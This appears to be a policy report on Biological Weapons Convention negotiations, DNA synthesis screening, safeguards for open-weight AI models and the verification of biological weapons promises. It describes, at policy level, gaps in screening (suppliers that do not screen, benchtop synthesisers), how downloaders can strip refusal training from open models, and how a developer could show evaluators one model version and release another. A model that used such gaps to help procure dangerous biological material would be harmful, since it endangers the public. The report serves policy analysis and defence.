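Good arguments support the consensus rule. A state that has been outvoted may ignore the result, and the states most likely to be outvoted include some whose laboratories matter most. The rule also protects small countries from terms that powerful ones write. These arguments are strongest for decisions that impose duties on governments and much weaker for a decision to let experts study a subject, because a government that dislikes their report can disagree with it. States parties could keep consensus for new obligations and let a large majority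 choose the topics for study, but Russia has shown no sign of accepting this.

### If the December session fails

Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic but that the process could implode without an agreement. He believes states parties would then be back where they were in 2021, because they would not repeat four years of work.

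Governments that want scientific advice could form a coalition and set up their own panel without anyone's permission. They could copy the design of the Reporting Committee, invite experts from every region and publish the results for all states parties. The panel could start within months and study AI first. But its members could not speak for the treaty, and developing countries might compare it to the Australia Group, in which mostly wealthy states coordinate export controls that others had no part in writing. The coalition would be easier to trust if any state could join and if it also paid for some cooperation projects.

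Guthrie reports in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) that some delegates have privately wondered whether to use the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The protocol bans the use of biological weapons, so its members could reasonably discuss how to investigate an alleged attack and what scientific advice investigators would need. It has no equivalent of Article X, so negotiators would not have to balance two mechanisms. That omission is also a political weakness, because developing countries would see that the move had removed the part of the bargain they care about most. The protocol also has no regular meetings or staff. It is a poor fit for AI because it deals with the use of a weapon, and any help from an AI model would come months or years earlier.

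The 2027 Review Conference has to consider the subject whatever happens in December. It can take decisions that the Working Group can only recommend, and ministers may give their delegations more freedom there. But the same states will attend under the same consensus rule, with many other matters to settle in about three weeks. Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks after a failure. The current programme of annual meetings also ends in 2026, so the conference would need to agree on a new one before the work could continue.

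The 2016 Review Conference could not agree on a programme of work, so it passed the task to the 2017 annual meeting, where states parties adopted a programme for the next three years. Delegates could do the same with any issues still unresolved after this December, if they can first agree to let an annual meeting decide them. Meyer has urged delegates to prepare decisions that the 2027 conference can put into effect at once. If the conference only starts another process, the science mechanism may have to wait until 2032.

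## Choosing a first agreement

Countries that want a first agreement on AI and biology have five realistic options. They could sign a joint statement, require common screening of DNA and RNA orders, share methods for testing AI models, set safeguards for open-weight and biological AI models, or work together on detecting and treating disease. Screening DNA and RNA orders is the best first step. Specialists have already worked out most of the details, it applies at the point where a design becomes physical material, and each government can require it under its own laws without waiting for a treaty. But it has large gaps, some of which the other options could fill.

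| First agreement | Who must act | Main cost | Risk it reduces | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement that AI must not aid biological weapons | Heads of government, foreign ministries | Almost none | Doubt about what each side accepts | Anything that depends on companies, laboratories or police |
| Common synthesis screening | DNA suppliers, makers of synthesis machines, regulators | Customer checks, staff to review flagged orders | Misuse by people who have to buy custom DNA or RNA | Other sources of dangerous material, states that make their own DNA |
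| Shared practice for testing models | AI developers, public testing institutes | Specialists' time, possible delays | Release of a model whose dangers nobody has examined | Models already released, the response to a bad result |
| Safeguards for open-weight and biological AI models | Developers, universities, research funders | Less open science, some lost business | Wide access to the most dangerous capabilities | Copies already downloaded, developers in other countries |
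| Disease detection and response | Health ministries, laboratories, vaccine makers | The highest, and it continues for years | Harm from an outbreak of any cause | The attack or accident itself |

### A statement, shared tests and health measures

A joint statement would be the quickest agreement to reach. It could read: "Our governments will not use AI to develop biological weapons, and will take measures to stop anyone under our jurisdiction from doing so." States parties to the BWC have already accepted both commitments, in Articles I and IV. The statement's value would be in applying them to AI by name, as Biden and Xi did for human control of nuclear weapons. INHR recommends that governments reaffirm the ban on biological weapons, and Chinese, American, Russian and Indian organisations endorsed that advice. Leaders might sign the statement, take credit for it and do nothing else. They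 could reduce this risk by setting a date in the same text for a second, practical measure.

Sharing testing practices would fit Bessent's plan to exchange methods with China. Testing institutes could explain how they design a study and grade the answers without revealing the questions. INHR adds that evaluators should test AI models together with the robots and software they might operate, because a model can look harmless when tested alone. The main limitation is that a test protects people only if the developer acts on the result. An agreement on testing would therefore also have to say what happens after a bad result, which neither government has proposed.

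Work on detection and treatment would protect people from the widest range of dangers, including natural disease and attacks by states. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University argues for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* news report. Many developing countries would prefer this option because it offers them equipment and training instead of restrictions. But this work is slow. Even the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, the fastest in history, left low-income countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) by IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP presents synthesis screening as a way to gain time while governments build these defences.

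### How suppliers check an order

A customer ordering custom DNA sends the supplier a sequence, the string of letters that specifies the DNA. Software compares it with "sequences of concern", which come from dangerous pathogens and toxins. The supplier also checks the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. IFP says this can involve reviewing the customer's publications and institution and consulting sanctions lists.

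A match does not mean the customer has done anything wrong, because vaccine researchers also need material from dangerous viruses. The supplier holds the order while a biologist examines the match and, if necessary, asks the customer about the project.

Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene from a listed virus. It names its vaccine project and the official who approved it, the supplier confirms both, and the order ships a little late. Another customer orders the same gene for a company that nobody can trace, and the customer does not answer questions, so the supplier refuses the order and reports it to the authorities. Software that checked only the sequence could not have told the two orders apart.

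Suppliers also need to keep records. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, advises everyone who transfers a sequence of concern to record the transfer. If an order that looked harmless turns out to be part of a plot, the police can use the records to identify the buyer.

### American rules and the bills in Congress

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on synthesis screening. Laboratories that receive federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* To qualify, a supplier must screen every order above a short minimum length with software verified by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It must also verify customers, report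 concerns it cannot resolve, and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. The government will phase in the policy by October 2027.

The policy replaces a 2024 framework in which suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. Drew Endy of Stanford University, quoted by 王, says the move from voluntary action to verified screening is real progress. But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It is also less secure than a law, because a later president can revise it and NIST's part depends on funding that may not arrive.

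Two bills would go further. The Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate bill, S. 3741, in January. U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), as it is titled, would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, whoever pays for the research. Auditors would test suppliers at random, and courts could fine companies that broke the rules up to $750,000. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records that the House bill dates from 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

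The Senate bill has two weaknesses that matter for diplomacy. As introduced, it does not expressly require suppliers to keep records of their orders, and it does not apply to a supplier that sells only to customers abroad. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and cover sales to foreign customers.

H.R. 3029 is a separate bill that has advanced further than these but would do less. BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025) shows that it moved from the House to the Senate on 21 July 2026. The bill supports voluntary standards, and the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". All three bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and NTI is already looking to the next Congress.

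If American negotiators asked China to make screening mandatory for every customer, Chinese officials could reply that the United States has not done so itself.

### The open letter

On 3 June 2026, a group of scientists, technology executives and former officials published a letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. A federal biotechnology commission counted 69 signatories (NSCEB, 2026). They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

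GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and bases its case on how fast AI is improving. It also says that people can support screening whatever they think about AI, because scientists have known for decades about the weakness it addresses.

The letter shows broad support, but the AI executives gave up little by signing it. DNA suppliers would pay for most of the screening, while AI companies could release their models as before. The supporters are also closely connected. IFP helped organise the letter and published a guide to DNA security a day later. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, wrote the guide. This doesn't make their argument wrong, but a government should not treat the letter and the guide as independent findings.

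### China, Europe and the international standard

China has no mandatory national screening system, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Some large Chinese suppliers screen voluntarily. In 2017, BGI Bio-Solutions joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to check orders and customers. GenScript also belongs. According to ChinaTalk, parts of China's Biosecurity Law could plausibly support a screening rule. If so, Beijing might be able to act through regulations without a new law.

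The EU has included screening in its proposed Biotech Act. Britain issued screening guidance in 2024 (Peresson, 2025, *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*) and named mandatory screening as a priority in 2025. New Zealand has proposed legislation. IFP reported in June 2026 that no planned government mandate was yet in operation. The new American policy is therefore ahead of the others, even though it covers only federally funded research.

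In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20688-2, a standard for the synthesis of genes and genomes. It deals mainly with quality control, but Peresson points to a section on biosafety and biosecurity requirements. Like other ISO standards, it is binding only if a law or contract refers to it, and its uptake varies. It would still be a useful basis for an agreement between rivals, because neither the United States nor China would have to adopt the other's rules. A supplier could also follow one set of procedures for customers in both countries.

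### Does China host 34% of suppliers?

ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34%. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA and places 33% of them (about 66) in China, 25% (about 50) in the United States and 11% (about 22) in the EU. The difference between 33% and 34% is about two companies in IFP's approximate count.

The claim is therefore sound if it refers to companies, but it does not mean that China makes a third of the world's synthetic DNA, because suppliers differ greatly in size. *Protecting DNA Data Storage Biosecurity for an Abiological Application* (Diggans, 2025) notes that the industry consortium had only 40 members in 2025, at most a fifth of IFP's total. Yet ChinaTalk says that companies with roughly 80% of global capacity already screen. A diplomat could accurately say that about a third of the companies are in China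 and that nobody has published a reliable figure for China's share of orders.

### Why 95% coverage doesn't stop 95% of attacks

Suppose suppliers that screen handle 95% of orders worldwide, and screening stops 90% of the dangerous orders they receive. If a dangerous order were as likely as any other to go to one of these suppliers, the chance of stopping it would be 95% of 90%, or 85.5%, but a determined buyer would not choose a supplier at random.

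| Invented buyer | Chance that the order goes to a supplier that screens | Chance that screening stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 95% | 85.5% |
| Is equally likely to use either kind of supplier | 50% | 45% |
| Uses a supplier that does not screen | 0% | 0% |

Raising coverage from 95% to 99% improves the first row but does nothing for the last, because a buyer in that row needs only one supplier that doesn't screen and is willing to sell. A government that reports "95% coverage" is accurately describing ordinary customers, almost all of whom are harmless.

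IFP argues that screening by only some suppliers can still deter attackers, because those who can't tell which suppliers screen may be afraid to order from any. It compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. In IFP's model of a would-be attacker, raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers changes little, but the benefits grow quickly above 50% to 60%. IFP therefore aims for more than 80%.

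The comparison with car theft is helpful but too optimistic. A thief who steals cars for a living will eventually take one with a transmitter, whereas a group planning one catastrophic attack might need to succeed only once. There is also very little evidence for the assumptions in IFP's model about how much attackers know and how easily they give up. The model's conclusion that voluntary screening by a few more companies won't be enough is more convincing, because it holds under most reasonable assumptions.

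A deal between two states could only be a beginning. The United States and China together have about 58% of the suppliers in IFP's count, and adding the EU would bring the total to 69%. Even if every supplier in all three complied, about 22 more would have to screen before 80% of suppliers were doing so. Those suppliers could be in countries that took no part in the talks and have no specialist to write a rule.

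Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American conditions for market access may spread screening to other countries through economic incentives instead of multilateral diplomacy. One small example is a German supplier IFP spoke to, which bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. But a supplier that sells only at home has no such incentive, so Washington and Beijing would have to offer other governments free software, training and a say in the standard.

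### What a US–China screening agreement could contain

A short agreement would be enough. Each government would promise to require every supplier on its territory, including those that serve only private or foreign customers, to screen orders and customers to a standard based on ISO 20688-2. The same rule would apply to companies that make synthesis machines. The two governments would also name an office to handle suspicious orders from each other's territory. The most serious cases would go through the AI incident channel. The governments could also set a goal of helping a stated number of other countries adopt the same rules by a set date, perhaps two years later.

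ChinaTalk makes a good argument for why rivals could accept an agreement to screen DNA orders. A country that screens orders makes itself safer even if its rival does nothing, so it has reason to continue, whereas a country that keeps its promise in an arms control treaty may end up weaker if the other one cheats. The protection from screening would be incomplete, because buyers could still order from abroad, but neither side would lose a military advantage by going first.

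### The case against starting with screening

Suppliers object first to the cost. Software that checks sequences is cheap or free, but checking customers takes staff time. IFP cites a study in which a human review cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted one $1.18. A supplier with 10,000 new customers a year would pay about $140,000 for human review or $12,000 for AI-assisted review. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026) describes how, under a voluntary system, suppliers that skip the checks can undercut the others on price and speed. A legal duty on all suppliers would remove much of that advantage, which helps explain why large American suppliers support legislation.

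The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that Britain would gain £3.50 for every £1 it spent on mandatory screening. This figure is uncertain because most of the gain comes from preventing pandemics, and so depends on the same uncertain numbers about attackers' intent and success as the invented calculation earlier. The costs are much easier to estimate. Screening could still be worth paying for if the true benefit were half as large, but not if such attacks are far less likely than the analysts assumed.

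False alarms would affect honest scientists. If a supplier handles 100,000 harmless orders a year and its software flags 1% of them, staff have to review 1,000 orders, about four every working day. That workload is manageable, but some customers will face longer delays than others. A professor at a famous university has a long list of publications and clears the check quickly. A new company, or a laboratory in a country that suppliers rarely deal with, may wait weeks or be refused without explanation. The Senate bill would let suppliers offer faster review to established institutions and exempt clearly harmless products. This would reduce delays overall but might widen the gap between famous and unknown customers. An agreement should also give customers a way to appeal and help smaller institutions prove who they are.

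Privacy is a harder problem between the United States and China than within either country. A drug company's DNA orders can reveal what it is working on, and a Chinese company may not want an American supplier to report its orders to the FBI. American companies would have similar fears about Chinese suppliers. Some screening software runs on the supplier's own computers, so the sequence does not have to be sent elsewhere, and the bill in the U.S. Congress would protect customer information from public records requests. These measures protect trade secrets from competitors but not from governments. The two sides could agree to share only unresolved cases and to use the information only to investigate biological threats. ChinaTalk describes the Chinese state's existing verification of most people's identities as an advantage, but it is also a reason to limit what the state can do with the records.

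Another objection concerns benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the customer's laboratory, so no supplier sees an order. The new American policy requires new machines to block a job unless verified software has approved it, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gronvall points out that the rule doesn't cover machines already in laboratories, and that the government encourages but does not oblige manufacturers to buy back or replace them. ChinaTalk replies that the machines can't yet match the main suppliers. This is a good reason to set rules now, before they can.

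The most serious objection is that screening may become less effective. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, an update from Sentinel Bio, write that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless suppliers improve them. They have promoted screening for years and call the new American policy a big step, but say they would be willing to give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well. Governments should therefore review the technical standard often. The Senate bill would require a review at least every two years, compared with four in the White House policy.

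Screening also leaves some routes to dangerous material open, and no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. A sceptic could therefore object to governments using their limited goodwill on screening. The case for it is that synthesis has become much cheaper and few other measures would cost governments so little. IFP estimates that the materials for one historic experiment, which cost $300,000 in 2002, would now cost less than $1,000. Even so, screening should not use up the money or attention that health ministries need for other defences.

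### Why safeguards on closed models don't carry over

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can protect it by training it to refuse dangerous requests, using filters to inspect questions and answers, and looking for suspicious accounts. If the developer finds a problem, it can fix the model or suspend a user the same day.

Most of this protection disappears when the developer publishes the model's parameters. The filters and account checks run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover copies running on other people's computers. The model keeps its training to refuse, but anyone who downloads it can change that. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can publish a corrected version but can't remove the old one from computers that already have it. Developers of open-weight models therefore couldn't comply with an agreement that required "the same safeguards" for open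 and closed models.

ChinaTalk argues that China has a stronger reason than the United States to screen DNA orders, because so many Chinese models are open. Someone who used an open-weight model to design something dangerous would usually still need a supplier to make the DNA. Screening at that stage works the same way whether the design came from an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

### What developers can do before release

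Since developers can't take back an open-weight model, they have to do most of the safety work before they publish it. They should test what it can do with its refusals removed and with the biological software that users are likely to add. They can then compare the results with those of models that are already public. If an older model gives the same help, withholding the new one achieves little. If the new model is clearly more dangerous, developers could keep it on their own servers for several months and watch how people use it before deciding whether to publish it. They could also publish a version with weaker biological abilities.

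Developers could act earlier by leaving the most dangerous material out of training data. This would only slow the spread of these abilities, as the scientists at the London meeting of IDAIS acknowledged, but it is one of the few protections that remain after a model is downloaded. INHR recommends that developers of biological AI models assess the risks before they start work. This is sensible, because changing a dataset early is much easier than deciding what to do with a finished model that nobody should release.

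Many biological AI models come from universities, whose researchers often have to publish their work and have no staff to monitor users. Universities could offer the most sensitive of these models only through managed access. Developers could also help DNA suppliers. Teran, in *NTI*, describes a 2024 project to decide what design tools should record about their use, so that a supplier could learn more about the purpose of a doubtful order. These records would have to protect scientists' privacy, and they would be much harder to collect from a tool that runs on the user's own computer.

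Governments could adopt a rule for open models without banning them. A developer of a model above an agreed level of capability would test it, send a summary of the results to a national testing institute, and wait 30 days before publishing the model. If the institute found a serious danger, the government could require changes or managed access. Developers would object that a month is a long time when competitors release new versions every few months. The rule would burden Chinese companies more, because they publish more of their leading models. A developer in a third country could ignore it.

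The United States and China would find it easier to start with a rule for biological AI models trained on data about viruses that infect people than with one for general-purpose models. The narrower rule would affect far fewer developers and would keep chatbots, where the commercial rivalry is strongest, out of the negotiation. Public research funders in both countries could apply it first, as a condition of their grants.

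## Checking that states keep their promises

A promise not to develop biological weapons, unlike a promise to screen DNA orders, may leave the state that keeps it worse off if a rival secretly breaks it. States therefore want such promises to come with verification, a way to check whether others comply, but the BWC has never had one.

### Why biological work is hard to check

Nuclear inspectors can weigh a country's uranium and compare the result with its records. Inspectors have no equally simple check for biological weapons, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment and employ people with the same training. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, writes that an observer cannot immediately tell the two kinds of work apart, and that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible.

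Counting stocks doesn't help much either, because microbes multiply. A state could destroy everything it had before an inspection and rebuild from a tiny sample, whereas missiles take up space and take years to replace.

Even an inspector who sees everything in a laboratory may not learn what the work is for. Biodefence scientists have to study dangerous agents to test vaccines and detectors against them. In September 2001, American journalists revealed that US agencies had run secret biodefence projects. One project built a small model of a weapons plant in Nevada to see whether anyone would notice. The plant made only harmless microbes, and officials said the work was defensive and therefore lawful. But the United States had not mentioned the plant in its annual declarations under the BWC, and a foreign inspector who found it would have had to rely on the American government's account of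 its purpose.

Inspectors have nevertheless caught a government. Iraq told the UN that one of its main biological plants made animal feed. By 1995, UN inspectors had worked out that Iraq had imported far more of certain laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use, and that July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme. The inspectors succeeded because the quantities did not fit the stated purpose, which is the test in Article I of the BWC. They also had years of access under Security Council resolutions passed after Iraq lost the Gulf War, and no state will grant such access voluntarily.

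### What AI hides from an inspector

An AI model is much easier to copy and hide than a factory. A model with 40 billion parameters takes up about 80 gigabytes in a common format and fits on a cheap memory stick. If a government deleted such a model in front of inspectors, the inspectors could not know how many other copies existed. The computer that runs it looks like any other computer and gives off no chemical or biological traces. The same model may serve both a medical team and a weapons team. Only the questions and answers would differ, and a state can erase the records of these or never keep them.

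Satellites can detect the large data centres where companies train the leading general-purpose models. Satellite monitoring is of little use for biology, however, because a government laboratory can download an open-weight model, adapt it with its own secret data and run it on modest equipment.

A weapons programme that uses AI still needs buildings, specialised staff and supplies, and looking for these remains the best way to find one. But if AI models reduced the number of failed designs a programme had to test, the programme could be smaller and harder to find. This is plausible, but there is no public example of it.

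### The protocol that failed in 2001

States parties began looking for a remedy in 1991. A group of government experts known as VEREX examined possible measures and concluded in 1993 that none would be enough alone but that combinations could help. According to CBW Events, states parties have not studied the scientific and technical side of verification since.

A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The work was slow and very detailed. BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), a report on one session that March, counts 38 new working papers. In a later draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group, even the definition of the state that hosts a visit was in brackets, and a footnote recorded a disagreement about where to put the definition.

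In the spring of 2001 the group's chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and their most relevant laboratories and factories. It would also have created an international organisation to visit some declared sites, help states clear up doubts, and investigate suspected breaches. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not accept the text, even with further changes.

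The United States mainly argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a state could leave a secret site off its declaration or clean up a declared one before visitors came. Supporters replied that nobody had promised proof of compliance, but that a state with a secret programme would have had to keep up the same lies to more people for longer, and any other state could have asked for an investigation.

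The United States also feared that visits would expose secrets. They might have revealed gaps in its biodefence, and even a small sample could have given away a microbe, which may be a drug company's most valuable property. Supporters pointed out that the host could limit what visitors saw, and that American chemical companies already accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. American officials also complained that the visits were too weak, which was awkward because the United States had pressed for weaker visits during the negotiations.

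The last argument was about exports. Several developing countries hoped the protocol would loosen the Australia Group's controls, and American officials worried that it would. Supporters answered that each government would still decide on its own exports.

The Americans were probably right that the protocol would have missed a determined cheat. But they rejected it without offering a binding alternative, which left states parties with no visits. That December the United States tried to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year. The mandate still formally exists. Under the October 2025 draft from the BWC Working Group, any new verification body would leave it unchanged.

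### The verification text in the Working Group's draft

The draft would create another group, open to all states parties, to work out a verification system. In the October 2025 version, the group's subjects include inspections and remote methods, compulsory declarations, ways of investigating an allegation quickly, the cost, and whether the BWC needs its own organisation. The group would also consider how new science could weaken proposed measures or make new ones possible, which leaves room for AI in both roles. The draft would encourage states to try out measures with industry and report the results. The group would meet for perhaps 20 days a year and report by consensus to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, 31 years after the protocol failed.

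Setting up the group has broad support. The Dutch ambassador's statement *BTWC Working Group* backs the idea, and CBW Events found clear consensus on it in February 2026. But delegations disagree about what the group should aim for.

The sharpest dispute, mainly between the United States and Russia, is over the words "legally binding". According to the United Nations transcript of 17 August 2026, the United States wanted to delete the reference. Russia said that a verification mechanism could only be legally binding and that the text had to state this purpose. When Meyer asked the American delegate about the Russian position, the delegate replied, "we cannot do that." Canada suggested "including possible legally binding measures", which was close to wording that states parties had accepted in 2022. India wanted whatever emerged to apply equally to every state party. Russia and Britain then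 agreed that delegates had to decide whether they were creating measures or a mechanism before they could choose between "apply" and "applies".

Only a binding agreement can give inspectors a right of entry, and a state that is cheating will not volunteer to admit them. But a treaty takes years to negotiate and ratify, needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and is hard to amend when technology changes. Some delegations have suggested a binding core with voluntary measures around it. This would suit AI fairly well, since the duty to accept an investigation could stay fixed while the technical methods changed.

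Delegates have made more progress on scope. In February the United States wanted the group to concentrate on Articles I and II of the BWC, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Others wanted to include more of the treaty, and some wanted Article X, so that the group could also check whether rich countries were sharing technology. On 21 August, according to another United Nations transcript, delegates accepted a Dutch compromise modelled on Article I. The compromise covers prohibited activities, agents and toxins and their quantities, equipment, and means of delivery. An AI model is not an agent, a toxin, equipment or a means of delivery, so experts who wanted to discuss one would probably have to do so under prohibited activities.

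CBW Events reported that delegates had agreed on almost the entire list of subjects by the end of that session, but it did not record any agreement on the words "legally binding".

### Trump's proposal for an AI system

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reproduces the whole passage from a broadcaster's transcript. In it, Trump also called on every nation to stop developing biological weapons, blamed reckless experiments overseas for the pandemic, and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. He did not say what the system would examine, who would run it or what would happen when it found something. The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech.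 The official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2025), lists both biological weapons and AI among the speech's subjects.

It was still surprising for an American president to say this after more than 20 years of resistance to verification. Fluegel notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant". He urged states parties to treat the speech as a political opening rather than dwell on its technical faults. They could, for example, ask the United States to supply AI tools that help poorer countries prepare their declarations, which would also count as cooperation under Article X.

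The United States did little to follow up and submitted no working paper to the BWC meetings in December 2025. On 15 December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva with officials from three other departments. He listed ways AI could strengthen the treaty, such as improving the annual declarations, flagging worrying research, watching supply chains, detecting an attack early and tracing its source. According to The Trench, he mentioned verification again only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. When an audience member asked how anyone would know such a system worked, the speakers avoided the question.

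When the August 2026 session opened, the only working paper came from Iran and concerned attacks on medical and biological facilities, according to CBW Events. The CBW Events daily reports from that week describe American objections to several parts of the draft but no American plan for an AI system. Officials may be working on one privately. Until they publish something, other governments can respond only to a sentence from a speech, and the American position on binding measures gives them little reason to think that sentence will lead to enforcement.

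### What such a system could examine

AI could read far more material, in more languages, than any team of analysts, and find connections between documents that nobody would think to compare. It would look for signs that a country's activities do not match its account of them, though every sign in the table also has an innocent explanation.

| Source | Possible warning sign | Innocent explanation |
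|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and patents | A productive team stops publishing | The team has joined a company |
| Trade records | An institute buys more than its stated work requires | It is preparing for an outbreak |
| Satellite images | New fences and guards around a laboratory | The laboratory is protecting samples from theft |
| Annual declarations | A known laboratory is missing | A small ministry made a mistake |
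| Disease reports | An unusual outbreak near a laboratory | Scientists built the laboratory where the disease occurs |

The system would have the most data on countries that publish the most. A democracy with thousands of research papers and open company records would provide many opportunities for misinterpretation, while a closed state might hardly appear in the data. Corrupted data, which Vogel warned about in threat assessments generally, would also be a problem.

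Neither China nor the United States would trust the other's model, so several countries could each run their own on the same documents. If the models gave different results for a laboratory, reviewers would at least know that the evidence was open to interpretation.

### How a state could contest a finding

Suppose the system flags an Indonesian vaccine institute because its purchases have tripled. A fair procedure would begin by sending the Indonesian government a confidential question and the documents behind the alarm. The government would have 60 days to reply, perhaps with the contract for a new vaccine. Scientists from several regions would then close the case, ask for more information, or propose a visit. Indonesia could also run the software to see whether a small change in the data removes the alarm.

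This procedure works only if the accused state can see the evidence. If the alarm relied on an intercepted telephone call, the country that supplied the call would not want to reveal how it got the recording, so Indonesia could not examine the evidence and respond. Allowing only evidence that the accused may see would exclude some of the best information, but otherwise governments could accuse each other without showing their reasons.

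If doubts remained, states could use the BWC's existing procedures, which are consultation under Article V and a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. Russia used both in 2022 to pursue claims about laboratories in Ukraine, but the Council did not support an investigation. The Kingdom of the Netherlands (2022) took the episode as a sign that governments can distinguish fact from fiction. The episode also showed that the outcome depends on votes, and this would remain true even if a computer assessed the claims.

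### Why nearly all the alarms would be false

A system that sounds very accurate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 10,000 relevant facilities, 5 of them illicit, and that the system catches 95% of the illicit ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about 5 illicit facilities (4.75 on average) and about 500 legitimate ones (5% of 9,995), so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be right. Because legitimate facilities outnumber illicit ones by about 2,000 to one, even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

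Follow-up checks can improve this a great deal. The figures in the next table hold if each further check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent.

| Stage | Illicit facilities still flagged | Legitimate facilities still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 4.75 | 500 | 0.9% |
| After a second check | 4.5 | 25 | 15% |
| After a third check | 4.3 | 1.2 | 77% |

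The second check might be a review by specialists, and the third might be a site visit. If two analysts spent a week on each of the 500 alarms, the review would take 1,000 working weeks, or about a year's work for 22 people, while the BWC's support unit has four staff. Inspectors would then have to visit about 30 sites, and the countries concerned would have to let them in.

Each check also misses some illicit facilities. An illicit facility has about an 86% chance of being flagged at all three stages, so the chance of flagging all five facilities this way is only about 46%. In practice the checks would not be independent, because analysts who read the same misleading trade record as the software may make the same mistake.

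The 95% figure is itself optimistic, because nobody could measure it properly. Historians know of only a few secret state programmes on which to test a system. If the system recognised 19 out of 20 past cases, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. Future cheats would also study how it worked to avoid detection.

A country with 2,000 legitimate facilities would receive about 100 false alarms each time the system ran. If these became public, its government would look like the world's worst suspect merely because it had a large biotechnology industry. The organisers should therefore keep the early alarms confidential and call them questions, not findings. A small staff could then use the system to decide what to read first, but not to determine who had broken the treaty.

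### Which promises states can check

Negotiators can avoid part of this problem by choosing promises that leave evidence. The ratings below are judgements.

| Promise | How others could check | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a rule, such as a screening law | Read it, and watch for fines or court cases | High that it exists, lower that officials enforce it |
| Make DNA suppliers screen orders | Independent auditors send harmless test orders | High for suppliers tested |
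| Answer messages on the AI incident channel | Send regular test messages and time the replies | High for replies, low for incidents that nobody reports |
| Test open-weight models before release | Download the model and repeat the tests | Fairly high |
| Test closed models before release | Give outside evaluators access | Moderate, and dependent on the developer |
| Keep dangerous data out of training | Inspect records and question the model | Low to moderate |
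| Do no secret weapons research with AI | Intelligence, defectors, mistakes by the state | Very low |

Test orders give unusually clear results. If auditors sent a supplier 60 orders that it should catch, and it caught them all, the auditors could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 5% of such orders. This would hold only for orders like those in the test, and only if the supplier did not know which orders came from auditors. The United States and China could each appoint auditors the other trusted, and the auditors would not need to enter any government laboratories.

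The developer of a closed model could show evaluators one version and release another. Evaluators can record a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. But they would also need access to the developer's servers to confirm that the public is using the version they tested.

No currently proposed arrangement would give much confidence that states are not doing secret research. A dialogue could still include a promise not to do it, but in a political statement separate from the screening rules. If both were in one agreement, officials who could not verify the promise might refuse to sign the rules.

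### Whether openness helps without proof

Many diplomats think that states should disclose more even if nobody can prove that they have disclosed everything. In line with this view, the October 2025 draft encourages voluntary steps, such as inviting foreign experts to a laboratory, while stating that they are no substitute for verification. CBW Events (2025) counted 117 annual declarations submitted in 2025, the sixth record in a row.

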